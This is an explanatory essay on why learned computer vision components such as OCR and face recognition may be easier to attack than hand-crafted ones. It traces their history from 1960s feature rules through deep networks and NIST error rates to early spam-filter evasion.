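# Why learned computer vision components are easier to attack than hand-crafted ones, and when attackers began to try

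## Hand-crafted components, learned components and what counts as an attack

Computer vision is the use of computers to turn images into descriptions or decisions. Two of its oldest applications are optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into characters, and face recognition, which matches a picture of a face to a person. These systems consist of several parts, here called components. For example, one component of a cheque reader identifies a single digit, and one component of an electronic lock compares two faces.

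Engineers build a hand-crafted component by specifying its features, which are the quantities it computes from an image, and the rules for reaching a decision from them. For a learned component, they supply examples, and a computer fits the component's behaviour to them. Over about six decades, OCR and face recognition moved from hand-crafting towards learning. Learned components have since gained a reputation for failing badly when someone deliberately interferes with their inputs. Whether they deserve it more than the components they replaced depends on how each kind works and on what "vulnerable" means.

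### The letter A in a hand-crafted reader

*Document Image Analysis*, a textbook by O'Gorman and Kasturi, describes the common procedure for reading printed text. A program isolates each character, measures its features, and matches the measurements against those on file for each letter. It first reduces the grey scan to black and white pixels and removes specks. To find where a capital A begins and ends, it counts the black pixels in every column of the text line, since columns with few or none usually mark the gaps between letters. Many programs then thin the strokes to lines one pixel wide, so that bold and light versions of a letter have the same skeleton.

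The skeleton of a plain A has one hole, two junctions where the crossbar meets the legs, and two free ends at the feet, all of which the program can count. An H also has two junctions, but it has four free ends and no hole. An R can give the same counts as an A, so the engineer needs another measurement, such as the slant of the left-hand stroke. The rule might then be that a character with one hole, two free ends and a slanting left stroke is an A. The United States patent *Method and apparatus for handwritten character recognition* covers a reader of this type, which extracts vertical strokes, horizontal strokes and holes from a written digit and applies different rules to different types of character.

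Anyone who knows the rules can work out, without a computer, where they fail. A thin white gap at the top of the A, where the legs meet, removes the hole and creates two new free ends, so the A now has the same counts as an H. Similar failures also happen by accident. O'Gorman and Kasturi point out that noise breaks characters apart or joins them, thinning adds artefacts, and simple features often fail to carry over between serif and sans-serif typefaces.

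### The same letter in a learned reader

A learned reader receives the same patch of the page as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, so a 32-by-32 square becomes 1,024 numbers. It uses layers of arithmetic to compute a score for every letter of the alphabet, then outputs the letter with the highest score. No engineer chose the constants in that arithmetic, which are called parameters, or wrote code that checks for a hole or a crossbar.

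In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) made the case for this design with a network that banks used to read cheques. They mainly argued that recognition improves with more automatic learning and fewer hand-designed heuristics. Their convolutional network, a neural network in which each unit connects to a small patch of the image, still had knowledge about two-dimensional shapes built into its wiring and into constraints on its parameters.

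Training is a search for good parameters. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for all the parameters together, and F(x, θ) for the scores that the component computes. A loss function L gives a large number when the scores disagree with the label and a small one when they agree. Given n labelled pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), learning means choosing

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

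The chosen parameters are those with the lowest average loss over the examples. The usual way to find them is gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. If an image labelled "A" scores higher as "H", the step raises its score for A and lowers its score for H.

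A low loss on the training examples is of little interest in itself. What matters, LeCun and colleagues write, is the error rate in the field, and they estimate it on a test set that shares no examples with the training set. They also give a rule of thumb for the gap between the two:

test error − training error ≈ k · (h/n)^α

Here h measures the capacity of the machine (roughly, how complex a function it can represent), k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap if α is 0.5 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 1.

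All of this rests on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every training and test example comes from the same source of data and no draw influences another. An attacker has no reason to respect either condition. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes two ways to break the assumption. Attackers can present unusual inputs, such as a doctored stop sign, so the data no longer have the same distribution. They can also find one input that causes a mistake and submit it repeatedly, so the draws are no longer independent. If a digit reader errs on one image in a hundred, its test score predicts the 1 per cent error rate that ordinary customers see, but not the 100 per cent rate for someone who has found one of the misread images and keeps sending it.

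Hand-crafted readers also rely on an assumption like the i.i.d. one, although nobody writes it as a formula. O'Gorman and Kasturi say that feature-based readers perform reasonably well while the input stays within the limits assumed in design or training. An A with a cut at its apex is outside those limits. The i.i.d. assumption explains why good test results are poor evidence of security, but it doesn't show which kind of component is more vulnerable when an attacker violates it.

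### Hand-crafted features with a learned classifier

Unlike the two readers above, most systems of the 1990s and 2000s used mixed components, in which hand-crafted features feed a classifier (a function that assigns an input to one of several classes) that is fitted to examples. LeCun and colleagues present this as the traditional form of pattern recognition. Designers put most of their effort and knowledge of the task into the feature extractor, while the classifier was often general-purpose. Early learning methods could handle only short lists of numbers and classes that were easy to separate, so the feature extractor had to condense the image first. LeCun (2010) still called this arrangement the "time-honored approach" to computer vision.

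In a mixed reader the A becomes a short list f: one hole, two junctions, two free ends. Instead of writing a rule, the engineer measures f on many labelled letters and lets the computer record how often each combination occurs for each letter. In the Bayesian version that O'Gorman and Kasturi describe, the program picks the letter c with the highest probability given the features, where

p(c | f) is proportional to p(f | c) · p(c)

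The term p(f | c) is the probability that letter c shows those features, and p(c) is how common the letter is. If the apex of an A is cut, as before, the shape has no hole and four free ends. If 3 per cent of the sample A's had broken tops, the classifier gives some weight to the possibility that this shape is an A. But if 90 per cent of the H's have the same counts, and the two letters are about equally common, H is still thirty times as likely. The learned classifier therefore misreads the A because it relies on hand-crafted features that the cut has changed.

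This approach had many variations. Kahan, Pavlidis and Baird (1987), in *On the Recognition of Printed Characters of Any Font and Size*, thinned the characters, extracted strokes and other shapes, and clustered similar shapes together. Systems outside vision were built in much the same way. According to Anderson (2020), in *New Directions?*, a chapter on current problems in security engineering, the typical builder of a spam filter or payment-fraud detector collected a large body of training data, wrote custom code to extract signals, and tested which classifier worked best on them.

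A single system can also combine hand-crafted and learned components. A document reader has to locate the relevant field, cut it into characters, recognise each character and check the result against its context. LeCun and colleagues report that the standard method for handwriting used hand-crafted heuristics to propose many possible cuts and a recogniser to score the resulting pieces. A system with a learned recogniser can therefore fail at a step that an engineer wrote. A successful attack on such a system does not by itself show which component failed, and this complicates almost every comparison between hand-crafted and learned components.

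### What counts as an attack

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a component misjudges it. A poisoning attack changes the training data or their labels so that the trained component misbehaves. Attackers differ in what they want, know and can change, but all attacks are intentional.

Intent separates an attack from an ordinary error, and sometimes it is the only difference. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example, an input that someone designed to cause a mistake, because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. A shopper could take the same picture without that intent. Goodfellow also rejects the common requirement that the change be too small to see.

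His preferred definition covers only inputs to machine learning models. Read literally, it means that hand-crafted readers have no adversarial examples at all. That would partly settle by definition which kind of reader is more vulnerable. A fair comparison also has to count the A with the cut apex, provided that someone made the cut on purpose.

### Four meanings of "more vulnerable"

Calling one component more vulnerable than another can mean that a smaller change to the input causes an error, that an attack takes less effort to find, that there are more places to attack, or that a fault is harder to repair. A component may be more vulnerable in some of these senses but not others.

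The size of a change to an image depends on how it is measured. A cut through the apex of an A changes a few pixels completely, while faint shading over the whole letter changes every pixel slightly. Goodfellow gives figures for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 recognisable as a 4, but it moves the image by 4.8 in straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The closest pair of different digits by that measure, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart. If the measure is instead the largest change to any one pixel, the noise is smaller than the difference between the two digits, at 0.3 against 1.0. A claim that learned components fail under smaller changes therefore needs to name the measure, because one that counts faint shading as a small change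 can count the cut in the A as a very large one.

Even an attack that changes an image only slightly can be hard to find, but the way learned components are trained makes the search easier. To train a system end to end, LeCun and colleagues require each module to be differentiable almost everywhere with respect to its parameters and its inputs, which means that the effect of a small change in either on the output can be calculated. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use the same calculus to work out which way to change the pixels of any image. A hand-crafted feature such as the number of holes in a letter offers no such guidance, because almost every small change to a letter with one hole leaves the count at one, until a break in the stroke drops it to zero.

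The lack of a useful gradient is weak protection, however. Goodfellow describes defences that leave the attacker without a useful gradient but leave the boundary between the classes as insecure as before, so inputs made on a different model still fool the defended one. And where the rules are simple, as with the A, an attacker can quickly work out how to fool the component without a gradient.

By definition, a learned component can be attacked in more ways than a hand-crafted one, because it depends on training data. Those data determine the parameters that turn new inputs into outputs. Anderson lists at least four types of attack on such systems. An attacker can poison the training data, cause wrong answers in use, extract confidential information (a working copy of the model, or sensitive items from its training data), or submit inputs that take unusually long to process. A purely hand-crafted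 component has no training data to poison or leak, but it can still give wrong answers, and an attacker could still copy its behaviour or slow it down. The number of attack types does not show how hard each one is to carry out.

The evidence is most clearly mixed when "easier to attack" means harder to repair. Anderson reports that Google kept machine learning out of its search ranking for years because Amit Singhal, the engineer in charge, found it too hard to tell which of many inputs was responsible for a given result. If a network of hijacked computers was clicking on restaurants in Istanbul, changing a few "if" statements was easier than retraining a classifier. This favors rules when there is a single, known fault. But Anderson also reports that hand-crafted spam filters did not scale well enough for the large mail providers once spam made up most of the traffic. Retraining can also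 be an effective repair. According to Goodfellow, a defender who trains on existing attacks usually wins, but it is extremely difficult to defend against an attacker who adapts after the defender has committed to a model. These cases show what to look for in face and text recognition, but they don't settle the question for vision because they concern search ranking and spam.

### The two claims

The first claim to test is that learned components are more vulnerable than hand-crafted ones in at least one of these four senses. The second is that attackers began only when they had an incentive, once deployed vision components controlled access to something valuable.

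A competing explanation for the timing is that attacks began only once components were nearly always right, because only then did a strange error attract notice. Goodfellow observes that until about 2013 machine learning struggled even on ordinary test data, so most researchers took no interest in adversarial examples, since mistakes were "the rule, not the exception". This account fits academic attention better than it fits fraud, because a thief doesn't need the component to be accurate. If incentives determined the timing, attacks should turn up early wherever a component guarded money or access, even a mediocre component, and the attackers should be people who stood to gain. If accuracy did, the early attacks should come from laboratories and concentrate on the best models, whether or not anyone had deployed them.

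Accuracy and the incentive to attack are hard to separate in practice, because a bank will not use a cheque reader that is usually wrong. The two claims are hard to separate for a similar reason. Learned components spread in the same years that vision systems took over more decisions with something valuable at stake, so a rise in attacks on them could reflect weaker components, more valuable targets, or both. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where hand-crafted and learned components faced the same attack, and cases where a hand-crafted component protected something people badly wanted.

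## How face recognition and OCR came to be learned, 1960s to 2026

Face recognition and OCR developed side by side, and the American mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe worked on both at the start. But banks were using a learned character reader by the mid-1990s, almost twenty years before deep neural networks (networks with many layers of fitted parameters) took over face recognition. In between, most face systems combined features designed by engineers with statistics drawn from examples, so no single date separates the hand-crafted period from the learned one.

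### Templates, outlines and hand-marked faces

In template matching, the simplest approach to OCR, an engineer stores a small black-and-white picture of every character. The program compares the scanned character with each stored picture and reports the one with the most matching pixels. The method fails when the type on the page differs from the stored pictures. In the 1960s the industry partly got around this by designing standard typefaces, OCR-A and OCR-B, so that machines could tell the letters apart.

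Features that describe a character's shape, such as its holes and strokes, depend less on the typeface. Contour features describe its outline. The program follows the edge of the character, records which of eight compass directions each step takes, and counts the directions separately in each zone of the character, such as the top left. A D has a long run of vertical steps on its left side, where an O has a curve. Engineers chose the directions and zones, but the typical counts for each letter often came from samples.

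Learning also appeared early. Bledsoe and Browning (1959), in *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, projected characters onto a grid of 10 by 15 light-sensitive cells and grouped the cells into 75 random pairs. Each pair had four possible states, from both dark to both light. The machine learned each letter from samples, without a hand-written description, by recording which states each pair took. It then gave an unknown character the name of the letter whose record it matched in the most pairs.

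For faces, Bledsoe used measurements taken from photographs. In 1964 and 1965, he worked with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson on a system in which an operator used an electronic pen to mark points such as the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the peak of the hairline. The computer calculated 20 distances from the coordinates, including the width of the mouth and the gap between the pupils. It corrected them for the turn and tilt of the head, using a standard head based on measurements of seven real ones, then searched its records for the closest match. An operator could mark about 40 photographs an hour. A person still had to find the features, which was the hardest part for a computer, and almost nothing in the method came from data apart from the measurements of those seven heads.

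The face recognition program in Takeo Kanade's doctoral thesis at Kyoto University (1973) needed no human operator. It reduced a photograph to lines, then counted the dark pixels across narrow strips to find the eyes, nose, mouth and chin. When a step gave an implausible result, the program repeated an earlier one with different settings. It described each face with 16 numbers, mostly ratios of distances, areas and angles, and compared two faces by the distance between their lists of numbers. Given one stored and one new photograph of each of 20 people, it correctly identified 15 of them. Kanade had written every step himself, so he could trace a wrong answer to the step that produced it.

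### Eigenfaces, graphs and digits

Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, stopped measuring eyes and mouths. They treated a whole photograph as a list of brightness values, 65,536 of them for a square of 256 by 256 pixels, and let a collection of faces determine what to measure. Write Γ for a photograph, Ψ for the average of the collection and M for the number of photographs in it. The first eigenface is the direction u₁, of length 1, along which the photographs differ most from their average:

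u₁ = the u that maximises (1/M) · Σᵢ (u · (Γᵢ − Ψ))²

The second eigenface is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A new face then gets a short code, with one number for each eigenface:

ωₖ = uₖ · (Γ − Ψ)

A few dozen such numbers, or fewer, replace the 65,536, and the program compares two faces by the straight-line distance between their codes.

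Turk and Pentland chose a formula that calculated the directions from the photographs. It kept the directions in which the photographs varied most, but it did not use people's names, so it could not separate differences between people from differences in head angle or distance from the camera. In a test on about 2,500 photographs of 16 people, the system was right 96 per cent of the time when the lighting changed, 85 per cent when the head turned and 64 per cent when the face changed size. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, used the names to look for directions that separate different people while keeping photographs of the same person together. Their method made fewer errors under harsh changes of light.

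Elastic graph matching went back to landmarks. *Face Recognition by Elastic Bunch Graph Matching* (Wiskott, Fellous and colleagues, 1997) describes a program that represents a face as a net whose knots sit on points such as the pupils and the tip of the nose. At each knot the program stores 40 numbers, which measure how strongly the image there resembles stripes of five widths and eight orientations. To find the knots on a new face, it moves and stretches the net until the numbers resemble those of about 70 example faces on which a person has checked the points. The engineers designed the stripe filters and the net, and the examples supplied the range of appearances for each landmark. On frontal photographs from FERET, a collection funded by the United States military for testing such systems, the program ranked the right person first among 250 people 98 per cent of the time.

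By then, OCR researchers were using training to determine more of the features. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a small convolutional network on 7,291 digits from American envelopes. Other programs found the postcode, cut it into digits and scaled each one to 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers designed the network's connections, and training set its 9,760 parameters, including the small filters that replaced stroke detectors. The network misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test digits.

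In 1998 LeCun and colleagues tested a later network, LeNet-5, on the MNIST digits. It misread 0.95 per cent of them, while a classifier that reduced each image to 40 numbers by principal component analysis, the method behind eigenfaces, misread 3.3 per cent. Both systems learned from data, so the comparison shows how much the network gained by fitting its features to the labels, but it gives little evidence of how well the best hand-written stroke rules would have done.

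### Bank cheques in the 1990s

LeCun and colleagues built their digit recogniser into a reader for cheque amounts. American banks print the account number on a cheque in magnetic ink and a special typeface, which machines could read long before neural networks. The customer fills in the amount by hand or by machine, and without an automatic reader the bank has to pay people to type it in.

The program first finds the places on the cheque where the amount might be. As in other handwriting readers of the time, hand-coded rules propose where to cut between characters, and a recogniser, here the convolutional network, scores the pieces. The program then looks for the combination with the best total score that forms a valid amount under a grammar that engineers wrote. The team first trained the network on single characters, then adjusted the parameters of the whole system to read complete amounts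 correctly.

Such a system could make money for a bank if it read at least half the cheques correctly, misread no more than 1 per cent and passed the rest to a person. On 646 business cheques with machine-printed amounts, the system read 82 per cent correctly, misread 1 per cent and rejected 17 per cent. An earlier system with the same error rate had read 68 per cent correctly and rejected 31 per cent.

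The American company NCR began putting the reader into service in banks in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues report that it was reading several million cheques a day, and LeCun (2010) states that it read more than 10 per cent of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 misread amounts per million cheques, though a bank's other controls could catch some.

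Anyone with a chequebook could choose this network's input, and a misread amount could cause the wrong sum to be paid. Whether or not anyone exploited this, a learned vision component was handling payments on a national scale in 1996, about 17 years before researchers took up adversarial examples in earnest. If incentive alone determined when attacks on learned components began, cheque readers would be one of the first places to look for them.

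### Local features: SIFT, HOG and their relatives

The success of learned digit readers did not carry over to the rest of vision. Digit images are small, fall into ten classes and contain little background. For photographs, Csurka, Dance and Humenberger write in *From handcrafted to deep local features*, hand-crafted local features were "a key element of almost all computer vision applications" until deep learning arrived. A local feature is a distinctive point in an image together with a descriptor, a list of numbers that describes the patch around it.

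David Lowe's scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), described in full in 2004, became one of the most widely used hand-crafted features. It first looks for keypoints, which are spots it can find again in another photograph of the same scene. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred version from the next. The difference is large at blobs whose size matches the amount of blur. A pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is higher than those of all 26 neighbours or lower than all of them, counting eight neighbours in its own difference image and nine in each of the two adjacent ones. SIFT then drops candidates with low contrast and those on straight edges, where the position along the edge is uncertain.

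SIFT works out the keypoint's size from the amount of blur and treats the most common direction of brightness change around it as "up". It scales and rotates the patch to match before describing it, so the description stays nearly the same if someone enlarges or rotates the picture. SIFT divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and, in each square, adds up the strength of the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It scales this list to length 1 to cancel any change in contrast, reduces any number above 0.2 to 0.2 so that one strong edge cannot dominate, and then scales the list to length 1 again. To match two photographs, Lowe accepted a pair of keypoints only if the distance to the nearest descriptor was less than 0.8 times the distance to the second nearest.

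The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs (2005) developed to find pedestrians, skips the search for keypoints and describes a whole window of 64 by 128 pixels. At each pixel, with brightness I, it measures the change across and the change down:

gₓ = I(x+1, y) − I(x−1, y)  and  g_y = I(x, y+1) − I(x, y−1)

The strength of the edge is √(gₓ² + g_y²), and the ratio of the two changes gives its direction. HOG divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. In each cell it counts edges in nine bins, each 20 degrees wide, with every pixel's vote weighted by the strength of its edge. It then normalises the counts in overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells. If v is the list of 36 counts in a block, HOG replaces it with

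v / √(‖v‖² + c²)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An edge in shadow thus counts about as much as the same edge in sunlight. The window has 105 such blocks, so the description is 3,780 numbers long, and a learned classifier gives each of them a weight and adds them up.

Like SIFT, the contour counts in the old character readers tally edge directions zone by zone. Engineers set SIFT's grid, number of directions and limit of 0.2, but they chose many of these values by trying alternatives on test images, so data influenced the design too. Attackers later targeted SIFT directly.

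Local binary patterns are simpler still. As Csurka and colleagues describe them, the program compares a pixel with each of its neighbours and writes 1 where the value is greater and 0 otherwise. Eight neighbours give eight binary digits, and adding the same brightness to every pixel changes none of them. *Face Recognition with Local Binary Patterns* (Ahonen, Hadid and Pietikäinen, 2004) divided a face into 49 regions, counted the patterns in each and compared two faces by their counts. Regions such as the eyes got more weight, based on tests on training photographs. On FERET, the method found the right person for 97 per cent of photographs with a different expression, but for only 64 per cent of those taken at least a year later.

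Before a program can compare faces it has to find them, and Viola and Jones (2001) made that fast enough for a live camera. Each of their features is the difference in total brightness between adjacent rectangles. One responds to the dark band of the eyes above the lighter cheeks. The design allows more than 180,000 of these features in a window of 24 by 24 pixels, far too many to compute for every window. A learning procedure called boosting picked the useful ones, using 4,916 faces and a large supply of pictures without faces, and arranged 6,061 of them in 38 stages. The first stages use very few features and immediately reject most windows. The engineers defined the possible features, and the program learned from the data which ones to keep, how to weight them and where to set the cut-off.

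### How a learned embedding compares two faces

Object recognition changed first. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, with five guesses per image. The convolutional network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton failed to guess the right class for 15.3 per cent of the test images. The runner-up, which used hand-crafted local features, failed on 26.2 per cent.

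In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) of Facebook did the same for faces. They trained a network on 4.4 million labelled photographs to identify 4,030 people. They then removed the final layer, which named the person, and used the 4,096 numbers from the layer before it to describe any face, including those of people who were not in the training photographs. The system still used some hand-crafted features, local binary patterns, which helped find the landmarks needed to turn each face to the front.

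DeepFace was right on 97.35 per cent of pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of whether two press photographs show the same person. People scored 97.53 per cent. A method that fitted a classifier to a very long list of local binary patterns had already reached 96.33 per cent, so the first deep network improved on it by only about one percentage point on this benchmark.

FaceNet, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin of Google published in 2015, trained the comparison directly. The network f turns a face into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers scaled to length 1, which is a point on a sphere. Training uses three photographs at a time. Two of them, a and p, show the same person and the third, n, shows someone else. The loss is

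max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the stranger's photograph, n, is at least 0.2 farther from a than the matching photograph, p, is. Otherwise, gradient descent pulls a and p together and pushes n away. Trained on more than 100 million photographs, FaceNet reached 99.63 per cent accuracy on the same benchmark.

To compare two new faces, the program computes D = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖², which lies between 0 and 4, and declares a match if D is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, a pair at 0.8 matches. Many products instead report a similarity score, which rises as the faces get closer. Grother (2026), a scientist at the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses in the talk *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of different-person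 pairs that the system accepts. It also raises the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects.

Grother illustrates the progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 give the pair scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. One algorithm from 2014 gives a score that 48 per cent of pairs of strangers would reach, which makes it useless as evidence. For NEC's 2014 algorithm the figure is 0.2 per cent, which is much better but still too high for a match.

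The same threshold can produce different false match rates for different groups of people. For one recent algorithm set to a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000, Grother reports rates among men aged 20 to 35 from about 1 in 24,000 for some regions of birth to about 1 in 1,550 for others. Algorithms also often mistake identical twins for each other. These weaknesses depend on how close together training happened to place different people, so no engineer chose them and nobody could find them by reading the code.

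### NIST's error rates before and after deep networks

Face recognition improved a great deal without deep networks. When set to wrongly accept one stranger in a thousand, the best system in 1993 rejected 79 per cent of pairs of photos of the same person. That fell to 54 per cent in 1997, 20 per cent in 2002 and about 1 per cent in 2006, according to NIST's report on its 2006 test, by Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues. Some of the gain came from better photos, since the 2006 figure is for high-resolution frontal portraits in controlled light.

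Progress then slowed. Between 2010 and 2013 NEC, the leader, cut its misses by about 30 per cent, and its active competitors cut theirs by around 10 per cent. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) report these figures in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, in which they exactly repeated a test from October 2013. The test involved searching for a police photograph among 1.6 million people. The table shows how often the best algorithm failed to find someone who was there.

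| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person scores below a threshold that 1 in 1,000 searches for absent people would pass | 9.7% | 1.6% |

At least 28 developers now beat the best algorithm of 2013. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to developers replacing older methods wholesale with deep convolutional networks. They tested the algorithms as sealed programs, without inspecting the code, so their explanation rests on what they knew of the industry. Training data also grew, from roughly ten thousand people for early research networks to about ten million for later ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures how much the networks would have gained without the extra photographs.

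The size of the improvement also depends on the task. Misses fell about eighteenfold when a person would look at the top candidate, but only sixfold under the strict threshold that an automatic system needs. Among 12 million people, the best algorithm of 2018 missed 10.7 per cent of searches at that threshold. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match. Doors and border gates that decide without human help use the strict threshold, and an impostor has something to gain by fooling them.

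By 2026 the miss rate in the strict search had fallen about tenfold again. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that the French supplier Idemia missed 1.11 per cent of searches among 12 million people at the same rate of false alarms. NIST has revised its tests since 2018, so the comparison is approximate.

The newest error rates for comparing two photographs vary with the camera. In NIST's update of 1 September 2026, the best false non-match rate was 0.06 per cent between visa photographs and 0.20 per cent between police photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). When photographs from a self-service kiosk were compared with those from a border post, one algorithm achieved 0.53 per cent and the other leaders between 3.7 and 4 per cent. The police-photograph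 rate was measured at one false match in 100,000, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. Four developers achieved that rate, including TrueSight Laboratories with the first algorithm it submitted. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, reports that TrueSight then rose high in the search rankings too.

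An average product is much less accurate than the best ones. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 at comparing border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08 per cent. The best rate on such photographs in September was 0.16 per cent.

All these rates describe ordinary photographs. Grother says that a face search with a leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, the new one has limited quality problems, and nobody has manipulated the image. He also warns against giving a deep network anything unlike the pictures it was made for. In one of his examples, an image of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score against a different person's face. A poor image can therefore accidentally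 cause a false match as well as a miss.

### Why engineers switched, and where they hesitated

Convolutional networks were attractive mainly for their higher accuracy. Grother and colleagues also attribute the best algorithms' tolerance of poor image quality to these networks, which learn to ignore changes in pose, lighting and expression. An engineer designing features by hand had to anticipate each such change and find a measurement that stayed reliable despite it, whereas a network can learn to handle the change from more photographs that show it.

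The case for learning was weaker for tasks with less training data or a need for speed. *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features* (Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues, 2017) tested descriptors on matching photographs and reconstructing 3D scenes. The learned descriptors beat RootSIFT, a common variant of SIFT, but not its more advanced hand-crafted relatives. On rotated pictures, a fully learned method called LIFT scored 0.9 per cent in matching, against 12.8 per cent for RootSIFT and 17.2 per cent for a version that pools SIFT descriptors over patches of several sizes. LIFT also took 212 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while RootSIFT took 9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

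Good scores on the usual benchmark, which tests whether two small patches match, did not predict success in reconstructing a scene. Schönberger and colleagues also found that the learned descriptors' performance varied a lot from one dataset to another. SIFT accounts for rotation by measuring each patch's orientation, while how well a learned descriptor handles rotation depends on its design and training images.

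### From single characters to whole pages

The OCR program Tesseract moved from hand-designed features to learned ones while keeping the same name. Hewlett-Packard developed it between 1984 and 1994 and released the code in 2005, and Google then took over its development. Ray Smith, its main author, described the original recogniser in *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (2007). The recogniser traces each character's outline, approximates it with straight segments, and matches short pieces of it, by position and direction, against stored prototypes. Smith designed the features, and the prototypes came from 60,160 training samples in eight typefaces. A second classifier adapts to the document's typeface as the program reads.

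Version 4 of Tesseract, released in 2018, added a recurrent network called a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It reads a line of text in thin vertical slices and carries information forward from earlier slices, so it can use the preceding letters to help identify an ambiguous shape. It doesn't need a separate step to cut the line into characters, which often caused errors when letters touched or broke apart. According to the project's documentation, the developers trained the models for Latin scripts on about 400,000 lines of text in some 4,500 typefaces. Hand-crafted code still finds the lines on the page, and users can still switch to the old recogniser.

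By 2025, vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, could read a whole page at once. A network converts the page image into a sequence of numerical codes, and a language model then writes out the text in reading order, one fragment at a time, including tables and formulas. These models don't need a separate component to find the columns or lines.

One example is *olmOCR* (2025), by Poznanski and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They further trained an existing seven-billion-parameter model on about 260,000 pages transcribed by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the same kind of architecture in *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) to test how far it could compress a page. The model recovered about 97 per cent of the text when the page had up to ten times as many text fragments as image codes, and about 60 per cent at twenty times. *DeepSeek-OCR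 2* (January 2026) learns the order in which to process the parts of a page, whereas the earlier model processed them in a fixed sequence from top left to bottom right.

A cheque reader of 1996 could return only characters, and its engineers had specified which sequences made a legal amount. A vision-language model can return any text, and where the page is illegible it may fill the gap with a word that fits the sentence. Someone who sees only the output then has no odd character by which to spot the guess.

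## The first attackers with something to gain, 2003 to 2012

Learned components were reading bank cheques by 1996, but the best-documented early attacks on automatic readers were by e-mail spammers. Spammers earn money only from messages that people see, so good filters cost them sales. They first attacked filters that read text, and from 2005 they got around these by putting their messages into pictures. Filters then added OCR, and by August 2006 spammers were distorting the pictures to defeat it. In the same years, researchers and one artist showed that they could defeat image matching, face login and face detection, though in most cases there was no sign that criminals were doing so.

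### Text spam against learned filters

The first spam filters looked for a fixed list of words, so spammers changed the words. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* describes a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile. He pointed out that most people can read "V1agra" or "V i a g r a", while a simple word filter may miss both. Disguising words this way is an evasion attack on a hand-written rule, and it required no knowledge of machine learning.

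Learned filters, usually called Bayesian filters, count how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail, or "ham". For a message with the words w₁, …, wₙ, a simple version calculates

p(spam | message) / p(ham | message) = [p(spam) / p(ham)] · Πᵢ [p(wᵢ | spam) / p(wᵢ | ham)]

Suppose spam and ham are equally common, and a message has two words that are each 50 times as frequent in spam as in ham. The odds that it is spam are 2,500 to 1. Adding a random word that is equally common in both leaves the odds unchanged. But a word that is ten times as frequent in ham divides the odds by ten, and four such words bring them down to 1 to 4.

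A spammer therefore has to know which words a particular person's legitimate mail contains. Paul Graham, the programmer who popularised these filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not know this, because the words that most strongly mark mail as legitimate are the names of the user's friends and the vocabulary of the user's work. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that by August 2003 Bayesian filters were common enough that some spam was designed to get past them, but that Graham's own filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam.

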